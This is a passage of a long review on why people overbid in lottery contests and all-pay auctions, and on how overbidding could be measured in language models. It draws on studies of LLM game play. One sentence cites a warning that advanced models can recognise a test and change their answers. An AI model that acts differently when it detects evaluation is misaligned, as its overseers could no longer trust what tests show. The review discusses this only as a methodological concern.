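| Computer, bid known | Shared | 16% | 65% |
| Person, bid known | Shared | 23% | 50% |

Neither change alone did much to reduce bids above 4, but together they reduced them by almost three quarters. Even when participants knew the computer's bid, many couldn't work out how much to bid when the prize depended on a draw. Against a computer that bid 10, for example, the best reply was 3, but the median participant bid 11. Participants who scored higher on a test of numerical skill bid closer to the best reply in this version and copied the computer less.

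A computer opponent also removes any wish to beat another person. The last row of the table shows how much this matters, because the opponents there were people, who had to choose from a short list of bids and announce them. Participants bid above 4 slightly more often than against the computer, but much less often than against people whose bids they didn't know (23% versus 63%). The opponent was human and the players shared the prize in both of these versions, so the drop is good evidence that difficulty causes a large part of the overbidding.

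### What error leaves unexplained

Some groups bid more than error alone can explain. When the endowment equals the prize, the average bid in the logit model can't exceed half the endowment for any λ, and half is what players would bid on average if they chose at random. In two of the earlier experiments tabulated by Fallucchi and colleagues, average bids were slightly above this limit. Players with 16 to spend bid about 8.6 on average in Herrmann and Orzen's experiment, and players with 1,000 to spend bid about 513 in one by Abbink and others.

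Quantal response equilibrium also predicts the most common bids poorly. In the lottery with rising costs run by Chowdhury and colleagues, most participants bid between 20 and 30, but the model predicts that the most common bid will be below 15. The model fitted the shared-prize contests much better.

Differences between people's bids are also hard to explain as mistakes. If everyone had the same λ, their average bids over many rounds would be about the same. But in the ordinary lottery run by Chowdhury and colleagues, eight of the 36 participants had a median bid below 1, while others regularly bid far above the equilibrium. The low bidders may have understood the game best, because the best reply to three rivals who each bid the average of 26.2 is only 0.7. Sheremeta suggests that people may differ in how many mistakes they make, which would account for some of the variation.

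Masiliunas and colleagues argue that differences in motives can't explain why bids varied so much in the real contest. They simulated players with various attitudes to risk, fairness and winning, and none of the simulated groups came close to that variety. But after a random first bid, the simulated players always made the best reply to their opponent's last bid, given their motives. The simulations therefore rule out differences in motives alone, but not differences in motives combined with mistakes. Masiliunas and colleagues also accept that some motives could explain why the average bid is too high.

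Several of these experiments rely on sharing the prize among participants, which can't settle how much of the overbidding comes from the desire to win rather than from mistakes. Sharing makes payoffs easier to calculate, but it also means that nobody wins outright. Bids may therefore fall because participants make fewer mistakes or because they no longer have a contest to win.

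## How far do joy of winning and spite explain it?

Some people may understand a contest and still bid above the equilibrium because they want something besides money. Economists have concentrated on two such motives. Joy of winning is the value a player places on winning, apart from the prize. Spite is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to lower a rival's. Either motive would raise bids, and simple extensions of the contest model show by how much.

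### Putting a value on winning

Suppose that the winner receives the prize v and also a satisfaction worth w in money. A player who bids e against a rival total of S then expects

π = (v + w) · e/(e + S) − e

This is the original problem with a larger prize, so the same steps lead to an equilibrium bid of

e = (n − 1)(v + w)/n²

The overbidding rate is therefore w/v. For the median rate of 72%, winning would have to be worth 0.72v on top of the prize, or about 86 francs in a contest for 120. Players who value winning this much can lose money without making a mistake, because they are paying for the satisfaction of winning.

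A dislike of losing would have the same effect on bids as joy of winning. If winning brings a pleasure of w and losing brings a disappointment of d, the bid depends only on the sum w + d, so researchers cannot distinguish the two feelings from bids alone. Sheremeta noted in 2013 that nobody had yet tested a dislike of losing as a cause of overbidding in contests.

The model does not easily explain the effect of group size. Since w/v does not contain n, a fixed joy of winning raises bids by the same percentage in every group. But in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the overbidding rate rose steeply with the number of players. To explain this, winning the $10 prize would have to bring joy worth an extra $3.20 against one rival, $6 against three and $23 against eight. Beating eight people may well be more satisfying than beating one, and Sheremeta accepts that w could depend on the number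 of players or on the prize. But if w is chosen separately for each contest, the model can fit almost any average bid.

### Bidding for nothing

A more direct way to test for joy of winning is to remove the prize. In a 2010 experiment that Sheremeta describes in the survey, groups of four competed for 120 francs over 30 rounds, then bid once more for a prize of zero. Participants knew that they would pay their bids and that the winner would receive no money. More than 40% of them bid more than zero. Those who bid more for the zero prize also tended to bid more for the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would mean the two rankings of participants were identical).

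Spite over money can't explain these bids, because outbidding a rival for a prize worth nothing doesn't reduce the rival's earnings. Sheremeta himself raises two other objections. Participants may bid because they take the experimenter's request for a bid to mean that they should make one. And people who misunderstand the contest with a real prize are likely to misunderstand the one without, which would produce a correlation between their bids in the two contests even if nobody enjoyed winning.

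Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, repeated the test in a longer experiment that included a check for confusion. Each of 184 students played a single contest against one opponent for $8 and could bid up to $10. The equilibrium bid was $2 and the average bid was $3.62, an overbidding rate of 81%. Before bidding, the students took a five-question quiz on the rules and earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Later, 46.7% of them bid for a prize of zero, and the correlation between zero-prize bids and bids for the $8 prize was again 0.31. Students with lower quiz scores bid more for the zero prize, so confusion accounts for some of these bids. But the correlation was weak (−0.16), and zero-prize bids still predicted bids for the $8 prize when the regression included quiz scores.

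These results also give a rough estimate of how much of the overbidding comes from joy of winning. With v = 0, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)w/n², which is the amount that joy of winning adds to the bid for a real prize. The average zero-prize bid should therefore equal the part of the overbidding that joy of winning causes. Sheremeta's regression implies that this average was about 90 cents, compared with overbidding of $1.62 in the real contest. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that joy of winning explains 56% of the overbidding.

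Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with 188 students in *Strategic Thinking in Contests* and found a lower figure. Participants bid an average of 4.01 tokens for a prize of 8, when the equilibrium bid was 2. For a prize of zero they bid an average of 0.59 tokens, or 29% of the 2.01-token excess over equilibrium. The journal version, *Strategic thinking in contests* (2021), reports that only 25% of participants bid anything for the zero prize. Bruner and colleagues could not rule out that some of them bid merely because the contest was part of the experiment.

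People who bid nothing for the zero prize also overbid. In Sheremeta's regression, their predicted bid for the $8 prize is $3.43, 72% above the equilibrium. Wrong beliefs can't explain this in a contest between two players. Either these participants made mistakes or the test failed to detect their motive. Bruner and colleagues suggest it could have failed because some people may enjoy winning only when there is something to win.

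### Paying to play again

In *Who Pays to Win Again?*, Herbst (2016) instead measured how much participants would pay to restart a lottery contest after learning the result. A player who cares only about money would value a new contest at the profit they expect from it, whether they won or lost the last one. But compared with a theoretical benchmark, winners bid too much for a restart and losers bid too little.

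Participants who pay for a restart get another contest, so their bids are harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the experimenter than bids for a prize of zero. But the gap between winners' and losers' bids may have causes other than joy of winning. For example, winning may make people think they are lucky and so expect more profit from another round. Losers' low bids are also hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, in which everyone enjoys winning equally, because a second chance would then be worth more than its expected profit to losers too. Herbst interprets their low bids as a sign of frustration.

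Participants bid more in the restarted contests than in the first ones. Herbst attributes this to who paid to re-enter, mostly high bidders who enjoyed winning. If so, voluntary contests may attract the people most inclined to overbid, and experiments that assign everyone to a contest could understate overbidding.

### Adding spite to the model

A spiteful player also wants the others to do badly. The model that Sheremeta presents in the survey, from an experiment by Mago and others, represents this with a weight s on the group's average payoff, which the player subtracts from their own:

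u = (v + w) · e/(e + S) − e − (s/n)(v − e − S)

The last bracket is the group's total profit in money, since the players together receive v and pay all the bids. One more franc from any player lowers this total by a franc. A spiteful player counts that as a gain of s/n, so spite works like a discount on bidding. The first-order condition becomes

(v + w) · S/(e + S)² = 1 − s/n

and when everyone bids the same amount, so that S = (n − 1)e, the equilibrium bid is

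e = (n − 1)(v + w)/(n(n − s))

When s = 0, this is the joy-of-winning formula. When spite is the only motive (w = 0), the bid is n/(n − s) times the Nash bid of (n − 1)v/n², so the overbidding rate is s/(n − s).

At s = 1, players care only about how far they are above or below the group's average. The overbidding rate is then 1/(n − 1), so total bids equal the prize and the group breaks even. Spite can explain a group's losses only if s is above 1, which means that players would accept a loss if everyone else lost as much.

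The predicted rate falls as the number of players grows, but the observed rate rises. Matching the averages that Lim and colleagues found would require an s of about 0.5 with two players, 1.5 with four and 6.3 with nine.

The predicted fall in the overbidding rate depends partly on how the model defines spite. If players instead subtract a fixed fraction r of each rival's payoff from their own, the total weight on rivals grows with the group, and the overbidding rate is r for any number of players, so it still doesn't rise. For a given overbidding rate, both definitions imply that a player would pay the same amount to make one rival a dollar poorer. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, that amount is 32 cents in pairs, 60 cents in groups of four and $2.30 in groups of nine. It is hard to see why people would dislike each rival seven times as much when there are eight rivals rather than one,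 so spite is unlikely to be the main cause of overbidding in large groups. The amount of spite needed to explain overbidding in pairs is at least conceivable.

### How spiteful are the participants?

Several studies find that people who care about relative payoffs bid more. In the experiment by Mago and others, 51% of participants placed a positive value on winning and 67% behaved as status-seekers (their s was above zero). Participants bid less when they could see photographs of their opponents, which Mago and others attribute to reduced social distance. Sheremeta also cites Balafoutas and others, who used a separate set of choices to identify spiteful participants and those who dislike inequality. Both groups worked harder than other participants in contests of real effort.

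Someone can have a positive s without enjoying hurting others. In *The appearance of homo rivalis*, Herrmann and Orzen (2008) set out to measure the importance of spite in contests, but they also show that overbidding is in theory compatible with a concern for fairness. A player who hates to end up behind has a reason to bid high even without wanting to get ahead.

*Impulsive Behavior in Competition* reports how often people will pay to hold someone else back. The same 184 students made 12 choices between an equal split, which gave them and another participant $3 each, and an unequal one. When they could take between 50 cents and $1.50 from the other person at no cost to themselves, 13% to 17% did so. When it cost them 50 cents to make the other person $1 to $2 poorer, only 4% to 5% did. More of them, between 18% and 22%, gave up 50 cents to stop the other person from getting $1 to $2 more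 and overtaking them.

Spite alone would have to be much stronger than the students' choices showed to explain their bids. In a two-player contest, it would produce an overbidding rate of 81% only if players valued a dollar's loss to the opponent at 81 cents. The two cheapest of the 12 offers let students pay 25 cents to take away or withhold a dollar, and at least 72% of them refused both. For those students, spite could account for an overbidding rate of at most 25%.

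Students who took money from the other person at no cost to themselves bid $4.00 to $4.16 on average in the contest, but those who didn't still bid more than $3.50, at least 75% above the equilibrium. A contest may provoke a rivalry that choosing between two payments does not.

If spite towards other people were important, bids should fall when the opponent is a machine. Bruner and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox in which average bids were similar against a robot and against a person. Masiliunas and colleagues observed low bids against a computer when players shared the prize. This doesn't contradict Cox's result, because high bids were nearly as rare when participants faced a person whose bid they knew.

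### The reasons participants gave each other

People have little reason to answer carefully when asked why they bid as they did. Bruner and colleagues gave them a reason by having them compete in teams of two, where each member had to persuade the other. Each member first sent their partner a suggested bid and a message of up to 200 words justifying it. After reading the partner's message, each entered a final bid, and the computer randomly picked one of the two as the team's bid against another pair. Both members paid that bid, and both received the full prize if they won, so neither had any reason to mislead the other.

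All participants had already played an ordinary contest alone, without learning the result. On average, they suggested that their team bid 3.97 tokens, almost the same as the 4.01 they had bid alone. Nearly 40% suggested exactly their own earlier bid, so the messages also offer some insight into individual bids.

Two research assistants independently sorted the 188 messages into categories. One judged that 139 messages weighed costs against benefits, while the other counted only 85. They agreed more closely on messages that emphasised winning with little concern for cost, such as "let's bet it all to make sure we win". One found 22 of these and the other 29. The people who wrote them had bid about 1.9 tokens more than others when playing alone, and they suggested about 2.4 tokens more for the team. Both differences hold after controlling for participants' beliefs, test scores and attitudes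 to risk. Bruner and colleagues conclude that the utility of winning may be the strongest and most consistent predictor of bids.

This motive predicts who bids most, but it explains little of the average excess. Only 12% to 15% of participants wrote such messages. If each of them bid 1.9 tokens more for this reason, the average bid would rise by 0.2 to 0.3 tokens, out of a total excess of 2.

The messages also leave some doubt about the motive. One participant wrote, "Because the more tokens we have the bigger a chance we have of winning". This is true, but it leaves out the cost of the tokens. The writer may love winning, or may have forgotten that the team pays for its bid whether it wins or loses. Since the category required a lack of concern for costs, it probably includes both kinds of people. A separate category for confusion might have helped, but the assistants disagreed too often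 about which messages belonged in it.

Hardly anyone mentioned wanting to earn more than the other team. Each assistant assigned only one message to that category, and they chose different messages. People may hide their spite from a partner they don't know, but only one participant showed competitive preferences in a separate test where participants divided money between themselves and another person.

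### Comparing the explanations in the same people

Most experiments test one explanation at a time, so an effect attributed to spite or joy of winning may come from another trait that is correlated with it. Sheremeta's *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* measures all the main candidates in the same people. After the contest, the students guessed their opponent's bid and earned $2 if they were correct. They then bid for the zero prize and made the 12 choices about splitting money. After that, they made four choices that reveal common biases in judging probabilities and 30 choices between gambles and safe options, and took two tests. They learned no results until they had finished all eight parts.

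The first test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Sheremeta uses the score to measure impulsiveness. The second test measured general ability with seven mathematics questions from a preparation book for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test.

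| Measure | Explanation tested | Correlation with bid | Significant with all measures included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bid of the opponent | Beliefs | 0.33 | Yes |
| Correct quiz answers | Confusion about the rules | −0.21 | Only at the 10% level |
| Bid for a prize of zero | Joy of winning | 0.31 | No |
| Competitive choices | Spite | 0.19 | No |
| Refusal of gambles with possible losses | Loss aversion | −0.16 | No |
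| Preference for safe payments | Risk aversion | −0.04 | No |
| GRE questions correct | General ability | −0.14 | No |
| Reflection questions correct | Impulsiveness | −0.33 | Yes |

The biases in judging probabilities made no significant difference to bids. Attitudes to losses and risk make overbidding harder to explain, because they push bids down. If two players compete for a prize worth v and weigh losses λ times as heavily as gains, the equilibrium bid is v/(3 + λ). For an $8 prize and λ = 2, that is $1.60, compared with $2 without loss aversion. Almost all the students (95.7%) were averse to losses, yet even the most loss-averse of them bid more than $3 on average.

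Students who answered all three questions on the reflection test wrong bid $4.38, 119% above the equilibrium, while those who answered all three right bid $2.56, 28% above it. The first group could expect to earn 7 cents from the contest and the second 77 cents. Sheremeta concludes that impulsiveness is the most important factor in overbidding and the only one that remains significant when the regression includes all the measures.

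The regression doesn't quite support the second part of that conclusion, because the expected bid of the opponent also remains significant. It also doesn't rule out joy of winning. When only the reflection score is added, the estimated effect of a dollar bid for a prize of zero falls from 21 cents to 13 but is still significant at the 10% level. A single bid is a crude measure of how much someone enjoys winning, and a crude measure can easily lose significance when a regression includes a more precise one. All the measures together explain only a quarter of the variation in bids.

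It is also unclear whether impulsiveness is a separate cause. When Sheremeta presented the work at universities and asked how much to bid for a $100 prize against one opponent, full-time faculty very often answered $50, twice the equilibrium bid. Half the prize was also one of the most common choices in the experiment. People who choose half because it feels about right are making a mistake that a little calculation would correct, so the impulsiveness result supports error as an explanation and adds a likely source of the errors. But impulsive students also made more competitive choices and bid more for the zero prize, so the impulsiveness score may partly reflect a stronger urge to win.

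Other experiments find a similar pattern, but only in some conditions. In *Contests with money and time*, Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018) found that people with higher reflection scores made better decisions in all-pay auctions when they bid money, but not when they bid their time. In Bruner and colleagues' experiment, participants with higher scores bid less when they played alone, but did not suggest significantly different bids to a partner. Having to write down a reason for those suggestions may have made everyone less impulsive.

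### Matching the opponent

The table shows that beliefs affect people's bids in the wrong direction. The best reply to a high bid is a low one, but in Sheremeta's experiment, students who expected their opponent to bid more also bid more themselves, and 90.8% of bids were above the best reply to the student's own guess of the opponent's bid.

Waligora's dissertation *Behavior in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2016), partly written with Bettina Rockenbach, found the same tendency in repeated contests. Participants rarely made the best reply and tended instead to match the bid they expected from their opponent. If both players do this, their bids can stay above the equilibrium, because each keeps bidding high in response to the other's high bid.

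Waligora attributes the matching to a desire to win, after ruling out random mistakes, limited computational ability and a dislike of inequality. Part of the evidence is that direct hints about the best reply raised the share of participants who chose it to only about 20%. Masiliunas and colleagues saw a similarly low share in a lottery against a known bid, but a much higher share when the bid was known and the players divided the prize. A hint may therefore not be enough to make people understand, or trust, the best reply to a lottery. We would also expect a low share if people wanted to win the draw.

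### Which causes have the best support?

The evidence best supports error as the main cause of average overbidding. Quantal response equilibrium, the model of error-prone play, predicts that overbidding will rise with both the budget and the number of players, while a fixed taste for winning or for hurting rivals would predict neither increase. People who show no sign of these tastes also overbid by more than 70%, and those who do best on the reflection test bid much closer to the equilibrium.

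Joy of winning is a smaller but probably real cause. In the two experiments with usable figures, bids for a prize of zero amount to 29% and 56% of the excess, though some of those bids may reflect confusion or a wish to please the experimenter. Joy of winning is more useful for explaining why some people bid far more than others. Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, also suggest that differences in joy of winning may explain the overbidding they observed. Such a motive would also help explain the few experiments in which average bids were too high to result from error alone.

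Spite has the weakest support of the three. Competitive people bid somewhat more, but few participants will pay much to make someone else poorer, and a spite model can match bids in large groups only by assuming implausibly strong hostility. A dislike of falling behind is more common than spite and may raise bids in two-person contests.

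## How can overbidding be measured in a language model?

The contest experiments on people relied on participants who wanted the money, had mostly never seen the solution and decided separately. A language model differs in all three ways, so an experimenter can't just give it the instructions from a human contest and compare the average bids.

### A player nobody pays

Economists pay participants according to their results in order to know what the participants are trying to achieve. A bid of 40 francs where the equilibrium bid is 22.5 counts as too high only because a player values the francs they keep. A language model doesn't keep any money, and although the experimenter can promise it some in the prompt, such promises seem to have little effect.

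In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under five versions of the prompt. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised 50 cents for each correct answer and 68.1% when it ruled out payment. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise. Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have "no effort margin", meaning that, unlike people, they can't try harder for a reward.

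This may go too far, because many models reason before answering and could reason for longer. Belotti and colleagues limited each response to about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), which left little room for longer reasoning. Accuracy also differs from bidding, because a correct answer is better than a wrong one under almost any goal, while a higher bid is better only if winning matters enough to justify the cost. A promise of money could therefore affect bids even if it left accuracy unchanged.

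Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models repeatedly divide a budget between options with different returns. Hypothetical pay had no substantial effect on how consistent the models' choices were. However, even perfectly consistent choices would not rule out a love of winning.

A model's goal in a contest must come from its prompt or its training. If the prompt tells it to finish with as many francs as possible, the equilibrium is a fair benchmark, and a higher bid means the model has followed the instruction badly. If the prompt describes the game without giving a goal, a high bid shows what the model does by default, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Experimenters have no common practice here. Of the 12 published experiments Wang and colleagues reviewed, four included hypothetical pay in the prompt, six did not, and two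 included it for only some tasks.

### A solution in the training text

The equilibrium formula for a lottery contest appears throughout contest research. A model trained on that research could answer 22.5 for four players and a prize of 120 without calculating it. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models sometimes recall memorised content instead of reasoning, and that the most advanced ones can recognise a test and change their answers.

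Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, bases a theory of how models and people differ on this kind of recall. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, the review from May 2026, Teo writes the two kinds of decision as

human choice = strategic baseline + δ

model choice = strategic baseline

The baseline is the choice that standard theory prescribes, usually the Nash equilibrium, and δ is the systematic human deviation from it. If the baseline in a contest is 22.5 and a person bids 38.7 (72% more), δ is 16.2. Teo attributes δ to the limits of human computation, such as working memory and attention. People approximate the solution and make systematic errors, whereas a model retrieves the solution from its training text and so skips the approximation that causes those errors.

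The theory predicts that δ will be close to zero when a model plays a well-known game. In an unfamiliar game, the model has to compute an answer and should deviate in its own way. Teo accepts that newer reasoning models do compute, but argues that processing budgets and context length limit them, so their errors should still look different from people's. The theory predicts that models won't overbid in an ordinary lottery contest.

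Teo supports the theory with a table of fifteen studies. Models generally split money more equally than people in bargaining games and cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas. In guessing games, they choose numbers closer to the equilibrium. Teo considers the lack of contest studies the most useful gap to fill. An experimenter can name a player's opponents or keep them anonymous without changing the equilibrium, and Teo expects people to deviate from it more when they face named individuals.

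The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Teo relied heavily on abstracts, so the column for the size of each difference contains more quoted phrases than comparable numbers. The table also lists two of the fifteen studies as having no human comparison.

The search also missed *Not Yet*, the Colonel Blotto tournament published in the same month. But the gap for the standard contest games appears to be real. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including one all-pay auction. However, Affonso reports only a competition index that combines several games and gives no human figure for the auction.

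### Do models play the textbook solution?

The prisoner's dilemma is a good test of Teo's theory because its solution is well known. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. If they play only once, in equilibrium neither cooperates. Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, so the model deviated from the equilibrium almost twice as much as people did. This result, which is in Teo's own table, contradicts the claim that δ is near zero for models in well-known games.

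GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Teo acknowledges that a model may miss the baseline because it is unable to find it. Affonso's results make this explanation less convincing. Across ten cooperation games, most with ten rounds, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's smaller models cooperated in about 40% of rounds and its larger ones in about 70%, so greater ability did not bring play closer to the equilibrium.

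Players in a repeated game can benefit from cooperating because the other player may cooperate in return, but this reason no longer applies in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 54% in round nine to zero. Affonso puts the usual human rate in the final round at 10% to 20%. Both models' training text presumably included the textbook argument for defecting at the end, but only Gemini 3 Pro played accordingly.

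A month after the review, Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reported results that also conflict with the original theory. The experiments used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models of different sizes. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero and people choose about 37 on average, but the largest model chose 44.44 at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the number the textbook argument reaches after two steps.

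The other game was a public goods game, in which players do best individually by contributing nothing to a shared pot. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

Teo now describes these models as players that retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and keep to it. Such a model could still overbid if it associated contests with a habitual bid, such as half the prize. The training text also includes reports of how people bid, so a model that recalls the research on contests might reproduce the human average instead of the equilibrium.

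### Teo's four tests

The May review proposes four tests of whether a deviation has the structure of human play:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result Teo expects |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on conditions | Relates deviations to the stakes, the wording, the type of game and whether opponents are identifiable | Human deviations vary with these features (p < 0.05) |
| Asymmetry | Measures how lopsided the deviations are | Skewness above 0.5 in size, in the direction that a proposed motive predicts |
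| Path dependence | Repeats the game and relates each choice to the player's previous one | The previous choice affects people's play but not a model's |
| Robustness to paraphrase | Describes the same game in at least five ways | Human deviations stay stable (standard deviation below 20% of the mean), while recalled answers change |

These tests can separate a structured deviation from pure noise, but they can't show why a player overbids. In a lottery contest, an error-prone player's bids also vary with the conditions and can have a long upper tail, so they could pass the first two tests even if the player has no desire to win.

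The paraphrase test has a different problem. People may fail it too, because describing a contest as a raffle changed human bids. So a model whose bids change with the wording isn't necessarily recalling an answer.

Teo also proposes testing models on a new game, after checking that its payoffs and names don't appear in the main public sources of training text. This is a better test of recall, though a model could still recognise a familiar structure under an unfamiliar name.

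### Many samples from one model

Researchers often simulate a group of players by giving one model the same prompt many times. The answers differ because the software chooses each token partly at random, but they usually differ less than people's do. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from each of four models for five decisions in economic games. As a fraction of the permitted range of choices, the standard deviation averaged 0.23 for people, 0.22 for a small Llama model, 0.11 for a small Qwen model, 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.

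A higher temperature makes answers more random, but it doesn't create different kinds of player. In Teo's experiments, it spread the answers more widely around a single peak, while people's choices clustered in several places. Combining models with different sizes and settings raised a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the human score of 0.200. The range of models' answers can also be too narrow. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), some people set minimum prices at the limits of the permitted range of 0 to 100, but the models never went above 80.

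Suppose a model bids 30 on average in 100 samples, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is only 0.2, so the average is clearly above an equilibrium of 22.5. But if a second description of the same contest produces an average of 21, the first 100 samples precisely measured only the model's response to one prompt. Collecting 1,000 more with that prompt wouldn't show how the model bids in general. The experimenter needs several wordings and several models, and should treat each combination of wording and model as one observation.

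Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. When Wang and colleagues asked models to choose from a list instead of giving any number they liked, the answers changed significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and decision. Putting 25 budget decisions into one prompt, instead of asking for them one at a time, lowered the small Qwen model's consistency score for choices about risk from 0.98 to 0.74. A contest experiment should therefore let the model enter any permitted bid and present each round separately.

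Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable than comparisons of whole distributions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reran nine experiments on business decisions with language models. The models often reproduced the effects the original experiments found in people, but the spread and shape of their answers often differed from people's. The most useful contest experiment would therefore change one feature of the game at a time and test whether bids change as each explanation predicts.

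### A contest experiment that separates the causes

In an example contest, four players each start with 120 francs and bid at the same time for a prize of 120 francs. The model is prompted to finish with as many francs as possible. The equilibrium bid is 22.5 francs, so if the model bids 30, its overbidding rate is 33%. Joy of winning worth 40 francs would produce exactly this bid if all the players shared it. So would spite with a weight of s = 1, where players care only about how far they finish above or below the group's average.

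The experimenter can then change the endowment, the prize or the number of players. The table shows the average bids that follow from the formulas in the earlier sections.

| Explanation | Original contest | Endowment of 240 | Prize of zero | Two players | Nine players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overbidding | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 30 | 11.9 |
| Completely random bids | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
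| Joy of winning worth 40 francs | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 40 | 15.8 |
| Spite with s = 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 13.3 |

A player who makes milder errors would bid between the bids in the first two rows. Error is the only explanation in the table under which a larger endowment raises bids, as it did in Sheremeta's test on people. A model that bid 30 with 120 francs and 45 with 240 would be making mistakes, perhaps by basing its bid on the largest number in the prompt.

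Changing the number of players further helps distinguish the explanations. As the group grows, the overbidding rate stays the same if joy of winning causes overbidding, falls if spite does, and rises if error does. If spite puts a fixed weight on each rival's payoff, the rate also stays the same, but the contest for a prize of zero can still distinguish this kind of spite from joy of winning.

The zero-prize contest needs a control because errors there can only raise bids. In the logit model of errors with λ = 0.1, a player who doesn't care about winning would bid about 9.5 francs on average, more than the 7.5 that joy of winning predicts. The experimenter can ask the same question again with no winner, so that players only pay their bids. Bids should fall to zero in this version if they came from joy of winning, and stay the same if they came from error. The control also helps identify models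 that enter a positive number simply because the prompt asks for a bid.

A model that bids 22.5 in the original contest may have calculated the answer or recalled it. To find out which, the experimenter can tell it what the other three players have already bid. The best reply is 30 francs if they bid 10 each and zero if they bid 40 each. A model that repeats the textbook answer would bid 22.5 both times, and one that copies its rivals would bid 10 and then 40.

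Another check is to use a less familiar rule. Suppose the draw includes 30 extra tickets that belong to nobody, and nobody gets the prize if one is drawn. The equilibrium bid falls to about 17.3, so a model that still bids 22.5 is probably applying the standard formula without adjusting it.

Disguising the contest is also useful, but only alongside the original version. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, presented the prisoner's dilemma to five small open models as a choice between blue and yellow. Three of the models cooperated in at least 87% of rounds, compared with 56% for people who kept the same partner and 28.5% for people whose partners changed. These three models didn't play the equilibrium even with the game's name hidden, but the effect of the disguise is unknown because Gao and Raffo ran no undisguised version.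 Their prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which could have changed its choices.

A disguised version of the contest might describe four companies that buy advertising to win a contract worth 120, with the same prize, costs and chances of winning as the original. A model that calculates its bid should still bid 22.5. If its bids move well away from that number, it probably relied on recognising the original contest. The test would need several stories, because a story about companies could itself make the model more competitive.

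The last change is to the goal in the prompt. If the only instruction is to win, the model follows it best by bidding all 120 francs, because every franc improves the odds, so that bid would show obedience rather than a love of winning. If all the players are instructed to finish as far above the group's average as possible, the equilibrium bid is 30 francs with four players and 60 with two. This version tests whether the model can act on a competitive goal it is given.

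The experimenter should also include a prompt with no goal. If a model bids 22.5 when told to maximise its francs but 60 when given no goal, it can play the contest well and its default behaviour causes the overbidding. A clearer instruction would then stop the overbidding. If the model bids 60 under both prompts, the changes to the endowment, the prize and the number of players can help show why.

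## What have artificial agents done in contests so far?

In May 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* found no published experiment comparing language models with people in a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction, and none seems to have been published since. No newer study appears to test language models by themselves in these games, in a dollar auction or in a war of attrition, where both sides keep paying until one gives up. The direct evidence comes from a few earlier, mostly small trials without human players. Experiments with other kinds of software, and games that only resemble contests, add some indirect evidence.

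### A contest with a shared prize

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) includes the game most like a standard contest. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, bid for shares of a network's capacity. The network operator divides the capacity in proportion to the bids, and every agent pays its bid. The payoffs are those of a Tullock contest whose players share the prize, so the same formula gives the equilibrium bid. With two agents and capacity worth 2 in total, each should bid 0.5.

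What the agents did depended on the prompt:

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit in the current round only | Agents made best replies and settled at the equilibrium |
| Maximise total profit over a stated number of rounds | Agents changed their bids slowly, so the outcome depended on their first bids |
| Maximise profit, with no number of rounds given | Bids were unstable and varied with the model |
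| Maximise total profit over ten rounds, with advice on how to cooperate | Agents cut their bids far below the equilibrium |

Yao and colleagues report no general tendency to overbid, but their test was easy. The first prompt included the profit formula and an instruction to ignore future rounds, so the agents faced a simple optimisation problem. People can also do well when the prize is shared, as some did in the experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues. Yao and colleagues did not run a lottery, which would have been a harder test.

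The prompt with advice included the point that if all agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also included instructions to signal cooperation with a bid well below the equilibrium, match low bids and punish high ones. In one run, the first agent cut its bid from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second cut its bid to 0.2. The first agent earned 0.57, up from 0.50 at the equilibrium, and chose to stay at 0.1. Its most profitable bid for the next round, if the second agent bid 0.2 again, would have been 0.43, for a profit of 0.94. It gave up that profit in the hope that the second agent would come down to 0.1 as well.

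Over three successive runs of ten rounds, the agents approached the outcome best for both. Since the prompt recommended low bids, this is better evidence that the model can follow advice than that it prefers to cooperate. In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see each other's bids, but bid somewhat erratically when they saw only the total. In theory the total is all they need, because an agent's profit depends only on its own bid and the sum of the others' bids.

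### Smaller trials with language models

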